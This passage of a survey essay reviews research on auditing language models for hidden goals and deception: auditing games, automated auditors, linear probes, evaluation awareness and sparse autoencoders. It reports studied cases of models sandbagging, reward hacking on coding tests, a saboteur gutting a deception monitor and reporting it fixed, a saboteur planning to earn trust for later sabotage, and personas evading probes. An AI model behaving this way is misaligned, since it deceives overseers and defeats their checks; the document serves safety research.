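Detection is easier to study, and researchers have been playing versions of Hubinger's game with language models since 2025. In March of that year, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. They gave the model to four teams that did not know the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Hubinger had envisioned a research team working on the game for years, and one reviewer of his proposal had expected auditors in short contests to fail.

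All four teams examined a model that had a hidden objective, so their results don show how often an audit would raise a false alarm. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models for this reason in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which tested whether auditors could detect models that hide their abilities during a test. The attackers mixed these sandbagging models with decoys that had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the auditors misclassified most of the models, including harmless ones. The models' internals were more informative than their transcripts, but the decoys' habits caused false alarms there too. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that ran the game, adds in its summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, that the more promising methods need deeper access to a model than outside evaluators often get.

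A human team can play a particular auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, while automated auditors can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three automated auditors built from existing language models equipped with tools, whereas Hubinger had sketched a model trained to read another model's weights.

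One agent runs open-ended investigations using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In 13% of runs, it found the hidden objective in the model that Marks and colleagues had built. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, but the rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. Another agent builds a test for a behaviour a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs the test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations at once and looks for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

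Winning the game with the hidden objective depended mainly on interpretability tools and a search of the training data. Hubinger's rules would not have let the auditor search that data, but a developer auditing its own model has good reason to do so. Anthropic warned that it had developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

### Whether access to internals helps

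Hubinger had allowed ordinary tests so that interpretability tools would have to compete with them. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two on 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They made four models for each behaviour, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour to instil it, and either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

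The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It examined each target 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if at least one guess was right. The table shows its success rate with chat alone and with some of the tools added.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Works on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |
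| Summaries of automated test conversations | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Making the model start its reply with chosen words, on many varied prompts | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Making it write the user's next message, on many varied prompts | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Making it continue plain text, on many varied prompts | Outputs | 58.0% |

A second language model wrote the varied prompts for the three best tools. Without those prompts, the three tools did no better than chat.

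Tools that work on internals helped with some targets. On models that had learnt the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they did worse than chat alone by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty, which adds to the model's internal state a direction associated with honest answers, did harm overall. Steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads.

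How much it helped to examine a model's internals depended on the behaviour. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one version of these models, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features. The tool picked out features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the auditor then asked about AI policy. The auditor succeeded in 14 runs with a method that describes internal activity in plain words, and in 15 with each of two tools that use only outputs. Other models gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that worked on internals helped the auditor find this. Making the models write the user's next message exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs,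 because they wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

Most of the tools for examining a model's internals read its activity on the same 50 general prompts. If a behaviour depends on who is asking, the relevant features may never activate on those prompts. This would be a serious limitation in the case Hubinger cared about most, where nobody knows what input would trigger the flaw. Reading the weights instead might avoid it.

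An auditor can fail even when a tool gives it a useful clue. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger auditor might have made the connection, so the tools may have performed poorly partly because the model using them was weak.

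These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that interpretability was key to discovering the hidden objective. The way the researchers made the target models may explain the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues based their document training method on the work of Marks and colleagues, and the tools that examine a model's internals did best on models trained this way. They also warned that all their targets may be unrealistically easy, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a network, while real misalignment might be more diffuse.

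Access to a model's internals looks more valuable when the auditor already knows what to check than when the auditor must first find something to suspect, as in *AuditBench*. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an audit for bias that changes a model's internal representation of a concept and measures how much its predictions change. The audit often revealed substantial bias where tests based on inputs and outputs had shown little, and a different set of output tests confirmed the bias.

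Results also vary from one bias to another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an automated auditor on 163 models with planted biases. All three tools that use a model's internals helped the auditor recover biases about race, but steering lowered its recovery score by 0.21 for biases about age.

### Audits of models on their way to release

Developers and outside evaluators increasingly rely on automated audits before a release, but many of these audits test behaviour and would not have counted as audits in Olah's sense. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human researcher who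 does this job in real audits then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both benign models. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for signs of deception, had emptied the program's lists of what to look for and reported that it was fixed. On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

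Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so their success doesn't show that the audit would catch a model that hides. In one conversation, an employee without the authority to do so ordered a saboteur to release another AI model outside the company. In its written reasoning, the saboteur raised the possibility that the situation was a test and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. It then refused, as a well-behaved model would. The written reasoning revealed its motive, but a model that left the motive out would have looked aligned.

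Interpretability is most obviously useful for detecting reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In April 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of that assessment, reports that when the model broke rules, its internals regularly contained representations of rule-breaking, concealment and strategic manipulation, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before its own staff could use the model as an agent. It found no coherent misaligned goals but considered the remaining risk more than negligible. In June, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 again reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internals indicated awareness that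 these actions were transgressive.

In these cases the model's actions had already shown that something was wrong, and examining its internals helped explain the problem. This is a more modest result than finding a flaw no test had revealed. The findings did not lead Anthropic to discard either model, so the audits informed decisions about risk and access more than they provided the second try Olah had in mind.

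Purely behavioural audits are less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested, as the experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 and its benchmark prompt illustrated. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested and did not always say so. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also assessed in June, mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

One response is to make the tests more convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites earlier work in which models judged audit conversations less realistic than matching real ones 95% of the time. In its own method, the auditing model drafts each of its turns in four parallel attempts, then criticises and revises them over two rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the share of comparisons in which the audit seemed more realistic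 rose from 10% to 26%, where about 50% would mean that audits were indistinguishable from real use. The target also mentioned less often that it was being tested.

Auditors with access to a model's internals can instead interfere with its recognition that it is being tested. In one 2026 assessment, Anthropic suppressed a model's internal representations of being tested. The model became more deceptive, and the increase was larger than in its recent predecessors, which suggests that behavioural tests alone would have overstated its honesty. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because changing a model's internal state can also produce behaviour that would never occur in normal use, as the false confessions under honesty steering showed.

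## Finding signs of deception inside a model

Nanda listed the search for deception separately from a full audit, as a fallback in case fully understanding a model proves too hard. The search needs only one kind of evidence, such as a circuit that predicts what the overseers will believe, and it might succeed even if researchers don't understand most of the model.

The chance that a partial search finds deception depends on how many parts of the model contribute to it, which nobody knows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher can read a random 1% of a model's parts and would recognise deception in any part that contributes to it. If only one part contributes, the researcher has a 1% chance of finding it. If 100 parts do, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the researcher initially thought deception was 20% likely, finding nothing would lower that to about 8% in the 100-part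 case but leave it at almost 20% in the one-part case.

### The inspector's advantage

The reason to expect that researchers could find signs of deception is Nanda's point that ordinary training gives a model no feedback on its internals. If two networks give exactly the same answers, training scores them equally, even if one represents its intention to mislead in a form that researchers can read and the other in a form that they can't. Training therefore doesn't favor the unreadable form.

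This shows only that ordinary training doesn't pressure the model to hide its thoughts, but nothing keeps them in a form that a particular tool can read.

Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, used a similar phrase for a different comparison, between people who want to make AI safer and people who want to make it more capable. Part of the argument also applies to deception, because researchers can examine pieces of a network without running all of it and so can study a dangerous model without releasing it. Hobbhahn added that if the biggest risks come from deceptive alignment, interpretability and related methods such as ELK are the most straightforward defence. Another advantage, in Hobbhahn's view, is that the tools work on networks at any level of capability. Hobbhahn conceded that this may fail for highly capable AIs that try to hide information, which are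 the models for which the inspector's advantage matters most.

A commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that if a model is trained on the whole internet, its training data will include any tool that researchers have published and what they expect to see with it. The person in Nanda's comparison with mind-reading aliens has no such information. The commenter wanted researchers to keep their best tools offline, which would hinder a field that improves its methods by sharing them.

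### What a deceptive model might not be thinking

Nanda himself reported one objection to his argument, which is that a capable model that expects people to read its thoughts may be able to deceive them without any openly deceptive thought when it acts. Similarly, a call-centre worker who reads out a misleading script can deceive a customer while thinking only about the next line. A tool that looked for deceptive reasoning during the call would find none. Researchers might still find the source of a model's deceptive behaviour, but they would have to understand much more of the model.

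The reader who compared human inspectors to five-year-olds argued that a sufficiently capable model might work out how to hide its thoughts even if training never taught it to. The inspector's advantage should therefore be largest with moderately capable models and shrink as models become more capable.

Another commenter doubted that deception was the right thing to look for. The commenter argued that even an aligned AI would probably consider deceiving its developers if they were delaying its release while unaligned AIs elsewhere grew more powerful, and that an active plan to kill people would be a better sign of misalignment. On this view, a detector that responds to any thought of deception would flag both aligned and misaligned models. To avoid that, researchers would have to distinguish lies a model considers from lies it intends to tell, which would make detecting deception harder than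 Nanda suggested.

### How a linear probe works

Much of the later work on detecting deception has used a tool far simpler than circuit analysis. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state and returns a score. To build one, researchers collect transcripts and label each as honest or deceptive. They run the model on every transcript and record its state at a chosen layer and word, which is a list of numbers called h. They then fit one weight for each number, a list called w, and a constant b. For a new state, the probe computes

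score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h means multiplying each number in the state by its weight and adding up the results. Fitting picks the weights that bring the scores of deceptive examples close to 1 and those of honest examples close to 0. Take a state of only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The state (2, 1) gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and a score of 0.88, while (0, 1) gives −2 and a score of 0.12.

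A linear probe's weights define a direction, so the probe works if the model represents deception, or something correlated with it, as a feature in the sense used for superposition. Running the probe takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged. However, it doesn't show how the model deceives, and it may detect some other difference between the two sets of examples, such as their tone.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A high AUROC can overstate how useful a probe is, because a developer has to choose a score at which to raise an alarm and can tolerate few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the deceptive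 runs, and at 1% it detected 18.9%. The deceptive agents were Gemini models, but the probe used the internals of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe could therefore detect only deception that was evident from the transcripts, not deception that could be found only in Gemini's internals.

### From planted triggers to hidden goals

In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that simple probes can detect sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a planted trigger appears. The result was encouraging, but this training creates two sharply different modes of behaviour, and the switch between them may be unusually easy to detect.

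*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios such as insider trading, where models deceived without being told to. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, so the probes had evidently learned something more general than obedience to an instruction to lie.

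It is less clear how well such probes generalize. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports that they fail even in simple cases and flag honest answers. The best universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight would have improved it by 0.108. The choice of instruction used to produce the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The paper recommends that developers train a probe for the specific kind of deception that threatens them, which is hard to do if nobody has seen that kind before.

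A model that learned to deceive because it was rewarded for it may be harder to catch than one following an instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues on four models that went through further training with automatically checked rewards. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the probes' average AUROC fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing, though results varied widely. The inspector's advantage depends on models being under no pressure to hide. This training never optimised against the probes, but researchers still could not reliably read the models with the tools they already had.

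*The Truth Was Never Gone* also suggests why a probe for truth might label truths as false and falsehoods as true. Probes fitted only on compliant examples scored near zero at the last layer. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples scored 1.000, even on a model trained with rewards to answer falsely every time, so the information was still in the model. The first probes probably failed because the truth and the model's answer coincide in compliant examples, so a probe can learn to follow the answer instead.

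Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, ran the largest test so far, for the research organisation FAR.AI. They looked only for statements that the model believes to be false, leaving aside whether it intended to deceive. Most of their 163,016 training transcripts show a model contradicting something established earlier in the conversation, so these can be labelled from the transcript alone. They then tested whether the probes could recognise lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript. They used both linear probes and larger ones that combine information from several layers and many words. They usually asked the model whether it had told the truth, then compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

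| Test | Why the model misled | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and coding tasks | Researchers instructed it to pursue a hidden side task | 0.987 |
| Sabotage in BashArena, a set of system administration tasks | The same | 0.980 |
| Politically sensitive questions | Its Chinese developer's training | At least 0.98, except on the smallest model |
| Denying a hidden goal of promoting a cloud provider, to a business customer | Researchers trained it to | 0.997 |
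| The same denial, to a free user | The same | 0.75 |
| Denying a hidden goal of doing badly at mathematics | Researchers trained it to | 0.63 |

On the sabotage tests, the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976, almost as high as the probes. The gap was wider at low false-alarm rates. At a rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than the language model Kimi K3 did as a monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not let the monitors read the agents' written reasoning, because they expect it to become less informative. While that reasoning is still informative, a monitor that reads it would be a stronger alternative to the probes than one that reads only actions.

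The hidden-goal tests come closest to what Nanda had in mind. Two models can give the same denial, one truthfully and the other falsely, so only their internals or training history can distinguish them. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built seven of the eight models and, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues, found probes ineffective on hidden goals. The newer probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.904 on five of the eight. But reading the internals was not clearly necessary, because comparing how likely the model was to admit the lie with how likely it was to deny it gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for one of the best probes.

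The model with the cloud provider shows how a deceptive model can escape a probe without hiding anything. It had learned to steer business customers towards renting from the fictional Bird Labs and to behave normally with free users. When a business customer asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a 2% false-alarm rate. When a free user asked, it caught 2% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. This resembles the call-centre worker's case, and it is a problem for a pre-release audit because the auditor may only meet the harmless persona. Hollinsworth and colleagues found something similar in the model that did badly at mathematics, where the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the model doing badly.

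### What planted deception can establish

In most of these experiments, researchers made the models deceptive because otherwise they could not have known the right answers. The successes show that a model's internal state can carry usable information about its own falsehoods, that probes trained in one setting can sometimes read this information in another, and that a probe can use little enough compute to run all the time. They don't show that a model that became deceptive by itself would represent deception in the same way. When a model lies because it was instructed to, a probe trained on it may partly learn to detect role-playing.

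The political falsehoods are better evidence on this point because no safety researcher planted them. But those models were repeating positions they had learned in training, not protecting a goal of their own as a deceptively aligned model would. A probe for false statements would also miss a model that misleads people with true ones.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that, on an earlier benchmark, standard detectors often failed when researchers applied them to another type of lie, particularly if the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. Failure on planted deception is more informative about real deception than success is, because a method that misses lies researchers planted deserves little trust with lies that nobody has identified.

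False alarms matter more in actual use than in these tests, because real lies should be rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie and a probe performs as well as the one on the business customers. Among 100,000 answers, it would catch 94 of the 100 lies but also flag 1,998 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 22 would be real. That might be accurate enough for choosing which conversations a stronger monitor should read, but not for concluding that a model is deceptive.

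### Nanda's change of mind

Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards against deception. In May 2025, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he called the reasoning behind that belief "an isolated demand for rigor". People who reasoned this way saw that a deceptive AI could fake its behaviour and concluded that they had to read its thoughts, but they didn't ask whether interpretability had equally serious flaws. He now expected that neither interpretability nor studying behaviour would give high reliability, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, for systems far more capable than people. He was not very confident in this forecast and said he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

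One of his reasons was the difficulty of proving that a model contains no deception. He asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. A commenter suggested running only the part that people understand. Another commenter replied that existing explanations capture perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models that they address. Nanda thought the proposal might help, but doubted that anyone could carry it out.

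Nanda instead proposed combining imperfect methods that make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 20% of deceptive models, together they miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same models. His other methods were mostly behavioural, such as questioning many copies of a model separately and looking for inconsistencies, or having another model read its written reasoning. He considered reading the reasoning an easier win than interpretability for the first very powerful systems, because he expected a model to need written steps for tasks at the limit of its ability.

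A researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI replied that future models may well reason in a form that people cannot read. The researcher also doubted that evidence from internals would convince others that a model was deceptive, which matters if the aim is to persuade other developers to stop. Another commenter defended part of the original argument, noting that companies train their models heavily to produce friendly outputs. The internals of commercial models may therefore be a more faithful guide than the outputs, the commenter argued, even if behavioural methods look better on academics' experimental models.

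Nanda continued the search for deception. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes his team at Google DeepMind turning away from complete reverse engineering towards methods it could test on current models. One of its examples is Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where the simple method of adding a direction to the model's internal state worked better than more complex ones.

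### When the model suspects a test

A model's awareness that it may be in a test affects every attempt to catch it deceiving people there. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Security Institute published in December, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

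A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to tell the two apart by examining models' internals, using an automated investigator with interpretability tools and a judge that scored each audit transcript. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the internals of Mythos 5.2 showed a link between awareness of a test and a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 43% shouldn't be compared directly with the institute's 96%, because they come from different tests. cheema complains that Anthropic said almost nothing about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model might act more carefully because it suspects a test or, as Anthropic acknowledges, it might only mention the suspicion.

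If a deceptive model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, even an accurate probe for false statements may have nothing to detect during testing. Developers would have to keep the probe running after release, when the model has a reason to lie and false alarms do the most harm.

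## Listing every feature to rule out dangerous ones

A probe detects one property that somebody chose in advance, and only on inputs where that property appears. The most ambitious argument for interpretability was that listing every feature in a model, and the connections between them, would remove both limits. Researchers could then check the list to rule out dangerous mechanisms, whatever input the model receives later.

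### From tests to a claim about every feature

In *Interpretability*, written for a 2021 request for proposals by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Olah divided safety failures into known and unknown ones. Developers can anticipate or easily observe a known problem, so testing will catch it and human feedback will probably fix it. An unknown problem is one that nobody thought to test for, and developers can't test every input. Software engineers face the same difficulty and deal with it partly by reading the code. Olah hoped that reverse engineering would make the same kind of review possible for neural networks.

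He had some evidence that examining a network's insides can reveal unexpected features. Researchers found neurons for religion, pregnancy, mental health and parental status in CLIP, a model that links images and text. Most work on bias had focused on a few categories such as race and gender.

Olah wanted a full account of a network to show that it holds no further surprises. One of his definitions of a full account was a "proof by induction". An auditor starts with a theory of what every neuron or feature does, then assumes the theories about one layer are correct and shows that the weights compute each feature in the next layer from the features in that one. Olah noted that the same process could verify some safety claims, but nobody had completed the process for any non-trivial network. InceptionV1 came closest, with about 30% of its neurons reverse engineered.

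In September 2022 Elhage and colleagues gave the argument its sharpest form, in the strategic discussion near the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Listing all the features would provide "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". A universal quantifier is the "for all" in a statement such as "for all features in this model, none serves to deceive". The argument has four steps:

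1. List: find every feature in the model.
2. Label: work out what each one represents.
3. Check: search the labels and connections for anything dangerous.
4. Conclude: state that the model has no dangerous mechanism.

This is worst-case transparency in Hubinger's sense, and it fails if the list omits a single feature that matters.

Elhage and colleagues advised against aiming for the simplest conclusion, "there is no deception feature". People deceive each other and write about it, so a model that understands the world should represent deception. An auditor who found no such feature should doubt that the list was complete. They suggested showing instead that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits, which also requires a complete list of connections.

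The idea also appealed to people outside Olah's team. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a reply from November 2021, argues that a deliberately destructive AI would be unlikely to surprise people who had a reasonably complete account of its thinking. It adds that partial understanding could settle disputes about how models generalise.

### How superposition hides the list

If every neuron stood for one feature, an auditor could list the features by going through the neurons. With superposition, this method fails even in the smallest case that Elhage and colleagues studied, where a layer stores two features in one dimension. An auditor who counted dimensions would find only one feature. The layer's state is a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the features' strengths. A positive h means that x₁ is active, and a negative h means that x₂ is. If both are fully active,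 h is zero, just as it is when neither is.

The auditor also cannot find the features one at a time. A standard procedure for perpendicular directions is to identify one, remove everything that lies along it, and search what remains. In the earlier example of three colours in a plane, red is at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). Removing the red direction leaves green at (0, 0.87) and blue at (0, −0.87), which lie on the same line. Removing that line leaves nothing, so the procedure finds only two directions for three features.

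Superposition also makes the connections between neurons harder to interpret. In Olah's example, an auditor who saw a "female" neuron excite a "nurse" neuron and inhibit a "doctor" neuron would conclude that the model was biased. It is much less clear what to conclude if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron.

Elhage and colleagues considered training models without superposition, finding the feature directions after training, or combining the two. They could remove superposition from their toy models by penalising activity in the hidden layer, but they expected this to make a real model perform much worse. Language models store facts about people who probably appear less than once in a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a model with a dedicated neuron for each such fact would have to be far larger. Most later work therefore focused on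 finding the directions after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Dictionary learning describes each state of a layer as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a list from a model's internal states, without anyone specifying the concepts in advance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic offered to the public. Earlier work had mostly dealt with much smaller models.

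For each state x, an encoder calculates how active every entry is, replacing negative values with zero. A decoder then uses these activations, f₁ to f_F, to rebuild the state:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here d₁ to d_F are the directions in the dictionary, F is the number of entries and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average, over many states, of

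loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² is the error in the rebuilt state. Without it, the autoencoder could achieve a perfect score by leaving every entry inactive. The sum in brackets penalizes activity, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each state from few entries. A larger λ favors fewer or weaker activations over accuracy. Each activation is multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions.

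Nothing in the loss refers to the features the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats recovering a particular structure as a separate endpoint from reconstruction and sparsity. In the three-colour example, red and green together give the state (0.5, 0.87), which also has length one. A dictionary can rebuild this state exactly from a red entry and a green entry, with a penalty of 2λ, or from a single "yellow" entry, with a penalty of λ. If red and green often occur together and the dictionary has room for a yellow entry, training will favour yellow, although the model has no such feature.

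The penalty on activity can also make the autoencoder miss a weak feature. Suppose a state contains one feature of strength a, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it, with length one. If the autoencoder gives the feature an activation of f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if a is below λ/2. The autoencoder therefore understates the feature, an effect called shrinkage, and misses it entirely if it is weak enough. Researchers have since changed the design to reduce shrinkage.

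*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs the data can reliably separate them without further assumptions. An auditor might then label a harmless feature and miss the dangerous one that always occurs with it.

### How much of Claude 3 Sonnet the dictionaries covered

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer, and many of the entries had clear meanings. One responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code, and when the researchers forced it to be highly active, the model reported an error in a correct program. Other entries were related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. The success with pictures is mildly encouraging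 for the argument, because a safety claim has to hold on inputs unlike those the researchers collected.

Larger dictionaries found more concepts, but they also divided old ones more finely:

| Entries in the dictionary | Inactive throughout 10 million tokens | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| About 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| About 34 million | 65% | 11 |

Because the San Francisco feature can divide into several features, it is unclear when the list would be finished. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, written by a DeepMind interpretability researcher in a personal capacity, describes a hypothetical model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large enough dictionary could list the nine combinations instead of the six features. At the extreme, it could have a separate entry for every example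 in its training data.

The list of features for Claude 3 Sonnet was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The listed features left up to 35% of the variation in the model's internal states unexplained. The researchers thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contained. With their methods, finding the rest in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had.

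Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. A dictionary with *n* working entries had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared roughly once every *n* tokens. By this rule, an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require about a billion working entries, more than 80 times the roughly 12 million in the largest dictionary.

Observing such a feature even once takes a great deal of text. If it fires on one token in a billion, the chance that it does not fire in n tokens is (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−n/10⁹). Reducing that chance to 5% requires n = 10⁹ × ln 20, or about three billion tokens. One example would hardly be enough for the autoencoder to learn from, and if it needed 1,000, it would have to process about a trillion tokens. The researchers' test for inactive entries used only 10 million tokens, so an entry that fired once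 in a billion tokens would have a 99% chance of appearing inactive.

If a dangerous feature never fires in three billion tokens, a developer can be 95% confident only that it fires less than about once per billion tokens. In a popular model that processes a trillion tokens, it could still fire 1,000 times. Even this limit assumes that the sample resembles real use and that firings are independent. The first assumption fails completely if the feature fires only after a particular event, such as a news story that does not exist yet. The text used for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries did not include conversations in the format people use to talk to the model.

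Olah's proof by induction would largely avoid this problem because it is based on the weights and doesn't require a feature to fire. But a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from activations, so the proof could not begin until the rare feature had fired.

### Misleading labels and dangerous combinations

Researchers usually name a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that this creates "a false sense of security", since most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already observed that the feature also activates weakly on other landmarks. They argued that strong activations, which did match the labels, affect the model's behaviour most.

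That evidence concerns whether the concept is present when an entry fires. But to rule out a danger, an auditor needs to know that the entry fires whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure. If an entry labelled "deception" responds to only some kinds of deception, its not firing is weak evidence that deception is absent.

A feature's label can also cause a false alarm. When the researchers asked the model harmless questions about itself, a feature for AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity was active. They cautioned that this did not imply malicious goals, and that knowing about lies is different from lying.

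Even with accurate labels, researchers would not know what the features do together. A model may represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", so the dictionary may have no entry for the city itself. A dangerous mechanism could be spread across features in the same way. For example, any model trained on a wide range of text might have, for innocent reasons, one feature for text that looks like a test and another for giving a weak answer. But if the first activates the second, the model will give weak answers when tested, and evaluators will underestimate its abilities. Twelve million features form about 72 trillion pairs, so nobody could inspect every pair by hand, let alone larger groups. Olah had hoped that networks would have some structure that made such inspection unnecessary. In a fictional example of success, he imagined finding that a model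 did all its social reasoning in 0.1% of its network, where any attempt to mislead people would have to appear.

It is still difficult to trace how the features interact throughout the model. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) examined spurious connections that arise because features share neurons. They had come to see these as a central obstacle to reasoning about a whole model. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which explain a model's behaviour on a specific example, were mainly a way to avoid them. Such a graph might show that deception played no part in one answer, but Elhage and colleagues wanted a claim that covered every answer the model could give.

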